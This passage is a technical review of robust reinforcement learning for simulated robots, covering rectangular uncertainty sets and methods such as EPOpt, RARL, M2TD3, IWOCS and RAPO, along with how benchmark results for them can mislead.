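Two versions are common. In an *sa-rectangular* set, nature chooses separately for every pair of state and action, as in the gait example, and some deterministic policy is optimal. In an *s-rectangular* set, nature chooses separately for each state, but it must fix the dynamics for all actions there before seeing which one the agent takes. The agent may then need to randomise, as in a guessing game. In an example from Grand-Clément with two states and whole-number rewards, the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.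 If nature's options in a state vary along a single line, mixing two actions is always enough.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because it lets nature choose the dynamics in one state without restricting its choices in any other, just as an agent in an ordinary decision process can choose its actions. Once the policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary decision process too, as the observation attacker does, but its actions are the allowed dynamics. The usual fast algorithms can therefore find the worst dynamics for that policy.

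Physical causes rarely separate this way, since a floor has roughly the same friction everywhere. This makes no difference in the gait example, because the slickest floor is the worst for both gaits. But suppose a robot must push a crate across the floor and then brake before the edge of a loading dock. On a slick floor, the push succeeds with probability 0.9 and the stop with probability 0.5. On a rough floor, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9. The robot therefore completes the job with probability 0.45 on either floor. A rectangular set also contains a floor that is rough during the push and slick during the stop, which lowers the worst-case probability to 0.25. If a more laborious method succeeded with probability 0.35 on any floor, a planner using the rectangular set would choose it, although pushing is better on both possible floors.

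### Why theorists keep the assumption

Without such structure, even computing the worst-case return of a given policy can be hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof in which the states are towns connected by one-way roads. The agent has no choices to make and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it. This rule couples the towns and means that the agent's average time to return home is at most the number of towns. The worst case is that every trip home takes exactly that long, which is possible only if some round trip visits each town once. Computing the worst-case return would therefore reveal whether such a round trip exists. That problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it quickly on all large networks.

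*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proved that Bellman-type equations give the right worst case for all possible rewards only if the set is rectangular in one of the two senses. The proof relies on the condition that, however one values the outcomes in each state, a single member of the set must be the worst in all states at once. The crate problem fails this condition because no floor is the worst for both pushing and braking.

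### The charge of excessive caution

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, argue that rectangular sets lead to overly conservative policies. For a pendulum with uncertain mass and rod length, a rectangular set allows both to change at every step, regardless of their previous values, so the policy is optimized against sequences that no real pendulum would produce. They also note, citing Wiesemann and colleagues, that with plenty of data, the smallest sets that contain the true dynamics with a given confidence are ellipsoids, which are not rectangular. A rectangular set with the same confidence has to include extra dynamics, which may be the worst in the set.

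One argument for the extra caution is that it also protects against dynamics that change over time. Grand-Clément shows that, for a policy without memory and a rectangular set, the worst fixed dynamics do as much harm as the worst dynamics that change at every step. Planning for the worst constant friction therefore also covers changing friction. This fails for other sets. In one of his examples, an agent earns 1 each time it stays in its current state instead of moving to the only other state, and a single number determines the transition probabilities from both. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst constant value gives a return of about 5. If the number can change at each step, the worst sequence moves the agent back and forth forever, and the return is 0. An engineer who assumes a constant value could therefore greatly overestimate the worst-case return when conditions vary.

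The reply is weaker when conditions really are constant. If a rectangular set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, some policy without memory is optimal for the worst case, so the planner need not search for one that learns. But a robot whose wheel is worn by a constant amount could do better by learning how it responds.

*Factor models* were an attempt to keep the coupling between states without making the problem intractable. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write the next-state probabilities for every state and action as a weighted average of a few shared distributions, the factors. The weights are known and the factors are uncertain. In the simplest case, two states share one factor and so have the same next-state probabilities. The problem is tractable if the factors vary independently of each other and the reward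 does not depend on the next state. Without the condition on rewards, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with one factor. In the paper's numerical examples, the factor-based policy had a better worst case than a policy planned for an s-rectangular set, and performed better under the nominal dynamics.

Six years later, Grand-Clément's paper with Si and Wang weakened the case for these models. Under the same conditions, a factor set gives every memoryless policy exactly the same worst-case score as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This is because each factor's worst version, the one that puts the most weight on bad states, is the worst for every state that uses the factor. Nature can therefore do the most harm in every state at once, despite the coupling. The advantage in the 2018 experiments must then have come from comparing sets of different size or shape. Grand-Clément and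 colleagues still consider factor sets useful for describing what is uncertain, but these sets cannot capture a problem like the crate's, in which the same friction helps in one place and hurts in another.

### Limiting how often or how fast the dynamics change

Another answer to the criticism is to limit how often nature can depart from the nominal dynamics. The "lightning does not strike twice" model allows at most k departures in a run. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state, then solves this larger problem with the usual method.

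In the gait example, take the lowest fall rates as nominal and let a slick patch raise them to the highest for one step. The robust choice then depends on how many slick patches are possible:

| Slick steps allowed | Robust choice | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fast | 13.8 |
| One | Fast | 10.7 |
| Two | Slow until one has occurred, then fast | 9.2 |
| No limit | Slow | 6.9 |

When two slick steps are allowed, the worst case is, oddly, that no slick patch comes and the robot walks slowly for no reason. The model also assumes that the agent knows how many departures have occurred. Grand-Clément stresses that this differs greatly from the standard problem, in which the agent observes only states. A robot might not know the count, because it could cross a slick patch without falling and never notice it.

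Zouitine and colleagues instead limit how fast the dynamics can change. They describe the dynamics by physical parameters ψ, such as mass and rod length, and require that ψ change by at most a distance L per step. This suits gradual processes, such as a rod that stretches with wear or traffic that builds up in a town. If L = 0, the parameters stay constant, and if L spans their whole range, nature can choose any ψ at each step, as before. The planner treats the pair (s, ψ) as the state and the change in ψ as nature's action. Value iteration then converges to the correct worst-case values, provided the agent can observe ψ.

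Usually the agent cannot observe ψ, so the guarantee does not hold. There may be no optimal policy that depends on s alone, and the values may not converge. As a substitute for ψ, Zouitine and colleagues give the policy its previous state and action as well as the current state, since a hard push that produces little movement gives some information about the robot's load. In simulated control tasks with slowly changing parameters, their methods outperformed earlier robust training, though the versions that do not require ψ have no proof of convergence.

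### Continuous states

The results so far assume a finite list of states, but a robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. A table can't hold a value for every such state, so programs approximate V with a formula that has adjustable weights. Robust value iteration may then diverge, because each round shrinks the largest error over all states, but fitting the formula to the new values reduces an average error and can increase the largest one.

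Earlier guarantees avoided this by keeping the uncertainty set small. One required the set to contain a reference dynamics model. No other member could make any outcome more than 1/γ times as likely as the reference did, or 1.11 times at a discount factor of 0.9. The fast gait fails this condition because its range of fall rates gives a ratio of 1.25 even with the most favourable reference, a fall rate of 0.24.

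*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removed such limits for sets of mixtures of a finite number of known alternatives. For a robot arm, the alternatives could be simulators with different joint friction and link masses, and their worst-case weighting can differ from state to state. The program needs only sample transitions from each simulator. The number of samples it needs to get within ε of the best worst-case performance grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. No method can improve on this rate. If the formula for V cannot represent the true values, that adds further error.

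The method assumes a finite set of actions, so continuous motor commands would have to be discretized. Its uncertainty sets are also s-rectangular, so the worst case can combine the high-friction simulator in one state with the low-friction one in the next. This is open to the same criticism of excessive caution as the crate example.

### Robustness from random behaviour

*Maximum-entropy training* has a proven link to robustness, although it doesn't specify an uncertainty set or search for a worst case. It adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward at each step. The bonus is a weight α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, −Σ π(a) ln π(a). The entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it chooses between two actions with equal probability.

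The link is easiest to see for uncertain rewards. Suppose a robot chooses once between two routes with rewards r₁ and r₂, which may change to any r̃₁ and r̃₂ that satisfy exp(r₁ − r̃₁) + exp(r₂ − r̃₂) ≤ 2. One reward can then fall only if the other rises. The policy's expected reward in the worst case equals its original expected reward, plus its entropy, minus 0.69. A robot that always takes the same route can therefore lose up to 0.69, while one that chooses each route with equal probability loses nothing. Maximising this worst case is the same as maximising expected reward plus entropy, with α = 1.

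The result is weaker for changed dynamics. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2022) proves that maximum-entropy training can maximise a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of dynamics. The original rewards must be positive, and the agent must train on a modified reward that uses the logarithm of the original and adds a term for the randomness of the next state. The problem and the policy determine the set of dynamics, so an engineer can't choose to protect against, say, a 20 per cent loss of friction.

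Ordinary maximum-entropy training, without the modified reward, gives the walking robot only a little protection. If it trains at the lowest fall rates with α = 1, it uses the fast gait on 59 per cent of its steps. At the highest fall rates this mixture is worth 5.7, compared with 5.4 for the fast gait and 6.9 for the slow one. A larger bonus helps only slightly, because it rewards mixing the gaits and the safe policy always uses the slow gait. No value of α makes the robot choose the slow gait more than about 55 per cent of the time or raises its worst-case value above 5.9.

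### A machine outside the set

A robust policy's guaranteed return is its worst-case return over the set of possible dynamics. If engineers build this set from data by a procedure that captures the true dynamics 95 per cent of the time, the real machine will achieve at least the guaranteed return at least 95 per cent of the time. This follows from the definition of a worst case, provided the dynamics stay constant.

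The guarantee doesn't cover a machine outside the uncertainty set, but the policy doesn't necessarily fail there. The loss depends on whether the policy uses the gait whose fall rate was underestimated, as well as on the size of the error. If the fast gait's true fall rate is 0.5 instead of at most 0.30, the robust robot loses nothing, because it never uses that gait. If the slow gait's true fall rate is 0.10 instead of at most 0.05, the robot's return drops from the guaranteed 6.9 to 5.3.

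Some events lie outside the set because nobody listed them as possible outcomes. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) defines robustness relative to a stated set of changed transitions and gives the example of a warehouse robot moving across a grid. An attacker who can only alter the probabilities of existing moves might delay the robot by putting other robots in its way more often. An attacker who removes a shelf can open a path to a stairwell that the robot could not reach before. Engineers who estimate transition probabilities by watching the robot while the shelf is in place will record no falls down the stairs, and enlarging the set may not help. These sets often include all dynamics within some Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimate. This divergence is infinite for any dynamics that allow an outcome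 the estimate rules out, so the set excludes falls down the stairs however large the engineers make it.

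## Simulation experiments: how robust training works

Robust value iteration needs a list of states and an explicit uncertainty set. Engineers who train a simulated robot usually have neither, only a physics simulator that calculates one next state at a time. Robust training therefore approximates the worst case by running the simulator under changed conditions and training the policy on the results. The methods differ mainly in how they choose those conditions.

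Most of the experiments use the MuJoCo physics simulator and the same few robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a cart that balances a pole. The legged robots earn reward mainly for moving forward.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization changes ordinary training in one step. Before each episode, the program draws physical parameters such as mass and friction at random from a chosen range. The policy doesn't observe the values, and a standard learning algorithm updates it as usual. If ω stands for the parameters and J(π, ω) for the return of policy π in a simulator with those parameters, the method looks for

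max over π of E[J(π, ω)],

where E is the average over the random draws of ω.

Engineers must know which parameters may vary and over what range, and they need a simulator in which they can set them. Otherwise the method adds little work, since an episode takes no longer than before and there is no opponent to train. However, a robot can perform well on average and still do badly in part of the range. In the gait example, a program that drew the lowest and highest fall rates equally often would teach the robot the fast gait, although the slow gait does better on the slickest floor.

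Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*. They built 19 tasks with one to three uncertain parameters each, trained ten policies per method on every task, and tested each policy at ten evenly spaced values of each parameter. On a pole-balancing task with an uncertain pole mass, policies trained with domain randomization had an average return of 932 but only 318 at the worst mass. They balanced most poles well but did badly with light ones.

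Choosing the training range is risky because a robot that falls outside it may meet conditions the policy was not trained on. Including many conditions that never occur lowers the policy's return, because the policy sacrifices performance to handle them.

### EPOpt: training on the worst fraction

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) also draws simulators at random, but it maximises the average return over the worst fraction ε of them. This average is called the conditional value at risk. With ε = 1 the method is domain randomization, and as ε shrinks it approaches optimising for the worst case.

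Suppose every degree of slickness is equally likely in the gait example, and both gaits' fall rates rise linearly with it. The fast gait is then worth 8.3 on average over all floors, and the slow one 7.9. Over the slickest tenth of floors, they are worth 5.6 and 7.0 on average. EPOpt would switch to the slow gait once ε fell below about 0.9.

In each iteration, the program draws 240 sets of parameters, runs the policy once with each, sorts the runs by return and updates the policy using only the worst fraction ε. At ε = 0.1 it uses 24 runs, so most of the simulation time produces no training data. Because each set of parameters gets only one run, a run can also land in the worst tenth through bad luck, even if its parameters make the task easy.

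Rajeswaran and colleagues varied Hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They tested the trained policies on a grid of parameter values:

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 |
| ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Varying the simulator nearly doubled the mean. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 then lowered the mean by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Both figures were lower at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.1.

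Learning was unstable when ε was small from the start, because the program mostly penalised bad runs before it had found good ones to imitate. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used ε = 1 for the first 100 of 200 iterations.

The researchers also tested training that left out a relevant parameter. A policy trained with a fixed torso mass but varying friction, damping and inertia still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied in training. They added an adaptation step to correct a training range centred on the wrong values. After each run on the target robot (here another simulated Hopper), the program gives more weight to parameter values that would explain the recorded motion. Starting far from the target's true mass and friction, this gave a return above 2,500 after five runs, roughly enough to hop through an episode without falling. The calculation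 takes a lot of computing when there are many parameters, and it needs a different sampling scheme if the initial distribution gives the true values almost no probability.

### RARL: an opponent that pushes

Nobody can list every way a simulator differs from a robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed representing the differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force at the contact points that opposes motion. A second agent, the adversary, learns to apply these forces to lower the policy's return.

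The training program holds the adversary fixed and improves the policy for some iterations, then holds the policy fixed and improves the adversary, and repeats. Both the policy and the adversary observe the true state. Engineers choose where the forces act and how large they can be, but they don't need to list the uncertain parameters. The adversary pushes both feet in Walker2d and the single foot in Hopper.

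Unlike random gusts, the learned adversaries pushed in ways that exploited the robot's current state. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay beneath it. When Hopper was on the ground, the adversary pushed it upward to reduce friction. Within its force limit, an adversary that observes the state can also oppose each correction as the robot makes it, which has much the same effect as weakening the robot's motors.

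Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary (RARL) and 50 without. The best RARL policy on Walker2d had a return of 5,854 in the undisturbed simulator, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training. On Hopper the returns were nearly equal, at 3,590 and 3,614, so training with an adversary did not clearly reduce performance in undisturbed conditions. When they changed the robots' mass or friction at test time, the RARL policies lost less return than the ordinary ones. But their only baseline was trained without any variation, so we can't tell from these tests whether a learned adversary works better than randomly varying mass and friction during training.

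Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces bias the training data and make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from completing its task. If a robot falls no matter what it does, its policy gets no useful signal about which actions are better.

Training the policy and the adversary in alternation can also be unstable. Tanabe and colleagues give a small game in which the policy picks a number x to maximise y² − x² + αxy and the adversary picks y to minimise it. Both should settle at 0. If each in turn makes the best reply to the other's last choice, x becomes αy/2 and y becomes −αx/2. With α = 1, y goes from 1 to −0.25 and then 0.06, and both x and y approach 0. With α = 3, y goes from 1 to −2.25 and then 5.06, and the magnitudes of x and y grow without limit. Stopping each phase early reduces this instability, but each side still learns in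 an environment that the other keeps changing.

Later work tried to restrain the adversary. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) attributes RARL's instability to adversaries that learn faster than the policy. It notes that stability conditions borrowed from robust control require more tuning and computation, and that an adversary confined to the policy's own actions does not represent a lasting change in the dynamics well. *LiRA* (2024) adjusts the adversary's strength automatically. In its experiments, the disturbance stayed near the level of ordinary noise for the first half of learning, then grew. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) keeps a group of adversaries and updates only the worst few. Updating the whole group worked badly even when the test opponent came from that group, a result the paper calls surprising.

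### M2TD3: following the gradient to the worst parameters

If engineers have a list of parameters and a range for each, the program can search those ranges for the worst values. Tanabe and colleagues designed M2TD3, an extension of the standard algorithm TD3, for robots whose parameters are unknown but stay fixed during an episode. One of their examples is a batch of factory-made arms that differ slightly from one another.

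The main change is to the critic, which now estimates the return from a state s and action a in a simulator with parameters ω. The program uses this estimate to calculate which small change in ω would lower the return. At each update, it adjusts the policy slightly to raise the estimated return, and adjusts its guess at the worst ω slightly to lower it. Each episode runs with parameters drawn at random, at first from the whole range and later from around the current guesses, so that the critic has data near the parameters it has to evaluate.

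A single guess at the worst-case physical parameters can get stuck at values that are worse than their neighbours but not the worst overall. M2TD3 therefore keeps five guesses, trains the policy against whichever currently looks worst, and replaces any guess that is too close to another or rarely the worst. On the pole-balancing task, one guess gave a worst-case return of 577, five gave 822 and ten gave 907.

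| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, randomization | Average, M2TD3 | Average, randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, one parameter | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Ant, two parameters | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Walker2d, two parameters | 3,140 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,540 |
| HalfCheetah, one parameter | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |

M2TD3 had the better worst case on 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomization had the better average return on 13. On Ant, M2TD3 had a lower average but a better worst case, as expected. On HalfCheetah, its average was a third lower and its worst case was no better. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that worst-case training is less stable than training on an average, which would explain how domain randomization can have the better worst case without optimising for it.

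They also tested how much performance is lost by planning for parameters that change at every step, which critics of rectangular sets consider too cautious. M3DDPG, which assumes a stronger opponent that can make such changes, had a worst-case return of −130 on the same HalfCheetah task, compared with 2,240 for a version of M2TD3 with the same underlying learning algorithm. The test parameters stayed constant within each episode, so M3DDPG was trained for changes that the tests did not include.

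### IWOCS: a sequence of ordinary problems

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) replaces the two-player game with a search for the hardest environment. Its method, IWOCS, relies on a theorem that holds for rectangular sets and policies without memory. Under those conditions, the best achievable worst-case return equals the lowest return across environments when each gets its own best policy. In the gait example, the best policy for each fall rate earns 13.8 at the lowest rates and 6.9 at the highest, and 6.9 is also the robust value.

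IWOCS trains an ordinary policy in one simulator, searches for the simulator parameters at which that policy does worst, and trains another ordinary policy with those parameters. To combine the policies, it takes the lowest value that any of the trained critics assigns to each action and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. It then searches for the simulator in which the combined policy does worst. If the policy does as well there as these values predict, IWOCS stops. Otherwise, it trains another policy in that simulator and repeats the process.

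In the gait example, robust training takes two rounds. In the first, the robot learns the fast gait at the lowest fall rates. The search then finds the highest fall rates, and at those rates a new critic assigns a value of 6.9 to the slow gait and 6.3 to one fast step followed by slow ones. The first critic values every option above 13, so the second critic's lower values determine the choice, and the robot walks slowly.

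For simulated robots, the search uses an evolutionary method that tries batches of parameter values and shifts toward the harmful ones. Each critic is reliable only in states like those it trained on, so IWOCS excludes a critic wherever that critic's companion model of the dynamics predicts the next state badly. If no critic is left, a policy trained by domain randomization takes over. All these networks must stay in memory. The policies together train for 4 or 5 million steps, the same number Tanabe and colleagues used for one policy.

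IWOCS averaged 1.88 for worst-case performance over 11 tasks, on a scale where ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. It did best on Hopper (6.34) and poorly on Ant (−0.27 with two uncertain parameters). The authors attribute the Ant result to a parameter range that includes almost zero mass and friction, where the robot moves so chaotically that even an ordinary policy is hard to train. A badly chosen range can therefore make the search fail at its first step. IWOCS's lead over M2TD3 may also come partly from its underlying learning algorithm, which, unlike M2TD3's, includes the maximum-entropy bonus.

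The search can also stop too soon. In four of ten runs on a task where a humanoid has to stand up, it found the same worst parameters twice and ended with the worst-case return still at 56,700. In the other six, the return rose to between 68,800 and 74,600.

A deeper problem is that a simulator with one mass and one friction coefficient isn't rectangular, so the theorem needn't hold. For example, a hidden load might pull a robot left or right for the whole run, and the robot must lean the other way. Each case is easy on its own, so even the hardest environment looks easy, but no policy does well in both without memory or a sensor for the load.

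### Pessimism from recorded data

All these methods train in a simulator where the program can change physical parameters or add forces. Some machines have only a record of past operation under one set of dynamics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), a method that uses such a record to plan for other dynamics.

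The uncertainty set contains all dynamics within a total variation distance ρ of those that produced the data. Nature can then move up to a share ρ of the probability from the best next states to the worst one. Panaganti and colleagues assume a fail state, such as a robot lying on the ground, that earns nothing and has no exit. The worst-case value of an action is then

reward + γ × max over η of ( (1 − ρ)η − E[max(η − V(s′), 0)] ),

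where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E averages over the recorded dynamics. No other dynamics appear in the formula, so the data are enough to estimate it.

If a robot falls on 5 per cent of steps and has value v while it stands, then with ρ = 0.1 the best choice is η = v, and the bracket equals 0.9v − 0.05v = 0.85v. This is the expected value for a robot that falls on 15 per cent of steps, so the worst case raises the probability of falling by the full 10 percentage points that ρ allows.

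RFQI alternates between fitting two networks. One learns the best η for each recorded state and action, and the other learns the resulting worst-case values. After enough rounds, the policy picks the action with the highest value. The proof that this policy comes close to the best robust policy assumes that the data cover whatever any policy might do under the recorded dynamics. Logs from a cautious human operator wouldn't meet this condition, because they contain no bold actions. Engineers must also pick ρ, which is a probability and doesn't translate easily into kilograms or friction.

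Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on a cart that balances a pole, with altered pushing force and random changes to its actions, and on Hopper with altered joint stiffness. RFQI held up better than non-robust training on both. On the cart, it matched a robust method that trains in several simulators, but it needed data from just one.

RAMBO (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) instead builds pessimism into a learned model. It fits a model of the dynamics to the recorded data, and an adversary then alters the model to lower the policy's return while keeping the model consistent with the data. This is RARL's two-player game with a learned model in place of the simulator. The adversary can change the model most where data are scarce.

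### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

Work in 2026 combined the same ideas in new ways. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) argue that training with an explicit adversary or a finite sample of simulators may miss the worst dynamics, which can lie between the ones covered. Their method, RAPO, uses the outcomes it has already sampled to calculate how much worse the outcomes could get.

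The training method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to limit how far the dynamics can depart from the nominal ones. The worst-case probability of each next state is its nominal probability times e^(−ηV), where V is the state's value, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger η shifts more probability to low-value states. If two next states are worth 10 and 5 and are equally likely, η = 0.2 changes their probabilities to 0.27 and 0.73 and lowers the expected value from 7.5 to 6.3. The divergence is then 0.11, compared with 0.69 if the worse state were certain.

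The right η differs between states and actions, and solving for it each time is slow, so RAPO trains a small network to predict it. Kim and Sreenath prove that an error in η changes the value only in proportion to the square of that error, which makes a rough prediction good enough.

As a second mechanism, RAPO keeps an ensemble of simulators that differ in mass, friction and other physical parameters. It estimates how much future reward the policy can expect after one step in each, then draws more next states from the simulators where this estimate is lowest, again within a divergence limit. In each training iteration, RAPO runs the policy in the nominal simulator, samples next states for the recorded actions from the ensemble, computes pessimistic targets, updates the policy with the standard algorithm PPO, and recalculates the weights.

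Like RFQI, RAPO assumes a rectangular uncertainty set, but the tests on walking robots fixed the parameters for each episode. Kim and Sreenath scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values, and treated 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range. On Walker2d, RAPO performed about as well as plain PPO inside this range. Outside it, PPO's performance collapsed, and domain randomization only slowed the decline. RARL was unstable and EPOpt was overly cautious, while RAPO lost little performance. Results on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper were similar. Removing either of RAPO's two mechanisms weakened the policy outside the training range, and removing both weakened it most.

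A harder test used a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a cable and must move the load along a set path. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, with random forces up to twice as large as in training.

| Method | Crashes in test | Tracking error in test (cm) | Tracking error in training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |
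| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |

The errors cover only flights that didn't crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they are. Kim and Sreenath base the crash rates on 20 episodes. Rates of 12 and 16 per cent aren't possible with only 20 episodes, so these figures are presumably averages over several sets. No crashes in 20 flights would still be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent. Even so, the gap to plain PPO is too large to be luck.

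RAPO takes more computation per step than PPO because it runs extra simulations, though each reported run that varied the ensemble size finished within 45 minutes. Too small an ensemble lowers the normalised return, which on Ant rose from 0.50 with 4 simulators to 0.62 with 16 and then levelled off. Engineers must still specify the parameters and set both divergence limits. In theory, the gap between nominal and worst-case value grows with the square root of the limit on next states, so even a tight limit can make the policy noticeably more cautious.

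### Adding robustness after training

The methods described so far set the trade-off between robustness and nominal return before or during training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves training unchanged and makes the trained agent plan more pessimistically. The method requires a learned dynamics model and a value function, which model-based training already produces, but it does not require a list of physical parameters.

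At each step, the program tries variations on the action that the trained policy suggests and uses the learned model to predict where each would lead. After each predicted step, it shifts the predicted state a short distance in the direction that lowers the state's value most, then continues predicting from there. For instance, if the model predicts that a robot will land upright, the program might change the prediction so that the robot lands leaning slightly forward. The program carries out the first action of the plan that does best under these shifts, then repeats the procedure at the next step.

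Shifted states may be unlike anything in the training data, which would make the model's predictions useless. Herremans and colleagues therefore use several learned models and cut a prediction short when the models disagree too much. Without this cut-off, planning did worse than the original policy on Reacher, a simulated arm.

The experiments varied Hopper's torso mass and friction, and Reacher's joint damping and gear ratio. Planning with pessimistic shifts reduced the drop in return compared with the unmodified agent in every case, including when two parameters changed at once. Planning without the shifts also helped a good deal on Reacher, so part of the gain there comes from planning itself. On Hopper, larger shifts helped up to a point, but performance declined at the largest size tested.

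The method shifts computation from training to operation. With predictions 20 steps deep, a planning step for Hopper took 0.09 seconds on a fast graphics processor, too slow for a robot that needs a command every few milliseconds. The listed setting for Hopper was 40 steps. For Reacher, with predictions of 5 steps, planning took about 0.015 seconds. The method also has no guarantee for plans longer than one step. The value function measures how good a state is in the nominal environment, so the shifts may target the wrong states when conditions really are bad. Herremans and colleagues reply that the most harmful states, such as an unavoidable fall, are usually harmful in both nominal and bad conditions.

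### What an author's own simulation can show

These experiments isolate causes well. Kim and Sreenath could switch off one half of RAPO and leave everything else the same, and Herremans and colleagues could separate planning from pessimism. Neither comparison would be practical on a robot that breaks when it falls. But every test perturbation was simulated, mostly by changing the value of an existing parameter. An engineer can't tell from a policy's success at 1.5 times the nominal mass how it would handle something the simulator leaves out, such as a loose cable or gear backlash.

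Comparisons between methods are less reliable, because the inventors of one method usually set up the others it is tested against. RARL improved on ordinary training in Pinto and colleagues' tests. In Tanabe and colleagues' main comparison, its worst-case return on a Walker2d task was 90, against 2,830 for M2TD3. But Tanabe and colleagues had given RARL a different learning algorithm and had its opponent choose a physical parameter instead of a force. Their argument about unstable alternation still stands, but RARL's low score may reflect these changes as much as the original method.

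Tuning can also make a method look more robust than it is. Every method here has a setting that controls its caution, such as EPOpt's ε, RARL's maximum force or the size of Herremans and colleagues' shifts. If researchers choose this setting by looking at results on the test perturbations, those perturbations become part of training, even if the policy never trained on them directly. Herremans and colleagues raised the size of the shifts until nominal performance collapsed, tightened the cut-off, and repeated this until they gained no more robustness. Measuring that gain requires perturbed environments, and they don't describe using a separate set from the one used for testing. They took Hopper's perturbations from Pinto and colleagues to avoid picking favourable ones, which is sensible but doesn't prevent tuning to them.

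The test grid can leak into training in other ways. Zouitine and colleagues also ran IWOCS with a plain grid search for the worst parameters, and scored the results on a uniform grid over the same range. This version averaged 2.04, compared with 1.88 for the evolutionary search. The difference is small and may only mean that grid search works well with two or three parameters. Testing at points between those of the search grid would have distinguished this explanation from leakage.

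A stricter design would tune on one kind of change and test on another. Rajeswaran and colleagues came close when they kept the torso mass fixed in training and varied it only in the test, and the policy tolerated less variation as a result. A similar test for the newer methods could use changes in mass and friction to tune how conservative they are, then measure the return under delayed commands or with a sticking joint.

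## Benchmark comparisons: how robust methods are scored

A benchmark puts every method through the same tests, so researchers can't choose conditions that favor their own. Researchers train each method several times with different random seeds, because results vary between training runs. They then run each trained policy, with no further learning, in simulators with one or more changed physical parameters. They usually report the nominal return, the average or worst return across the tested environments, or the share of its nominal return that a policy keeps under perturbation.

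These measures can rank the same policies differently. Suppose two policies have these scores:

| Policy | Nominal | Heavy load | Slippery floor | Average | Worst | Share of nominal kept in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 25 | 70 | 25 | 26% |
| B | 70 | 66 | 59 | 65 | 59 | 84% |

A has the higher average score, but B has the higher worst-case score. The average counts the three environments equally, although slippery floors may be rare. B would have the higher average only if the floor were slippery in more than about 42 per cent of runs, with the remaining runs split evenly between the other two environments. If the job requires a score of at least 50, B always succeeds, while A fails on slippery floors. If it requires at least 80, B never succeeds.

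The share of nominal return (return in the unperturbed environment) that a policy keeps can mislead on its own, because a policy that scores 30 everywhere keeps 100 per cent. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that its method lost 42.1 per cent of its nominal return when the robot's body changed slightly, while two competitors lost 62.4 and 78.9 per cent. An engineer would also need the returns themselves to see which method performed best after the change. A policy that falls from 100 to 38 loses 62 per cent but still outscores one that falls from 50 to 29, a loss of 42 per cent.

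The worst return also depends on how many environments the researchers test. If a policy's true return is 100 everywhere and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest measured return averages about 85 across 10 environments and about 68 across 1,000. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grid with the same number of runs per point.

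### RRLS: average against worst case

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) reports a reversal among trained policies like the one between A and B. The suite has six simulated tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, a pole on a cart, and a humanoid that has to stand up from the floor. Each task has ranges for one, two or three physical parameters, based on those of Tanabe and colleagues, and the suite has a separate set of disturbing forces. The test program divides each range evenly and runs the policy at every combination of values, which stay fixed during an episode.

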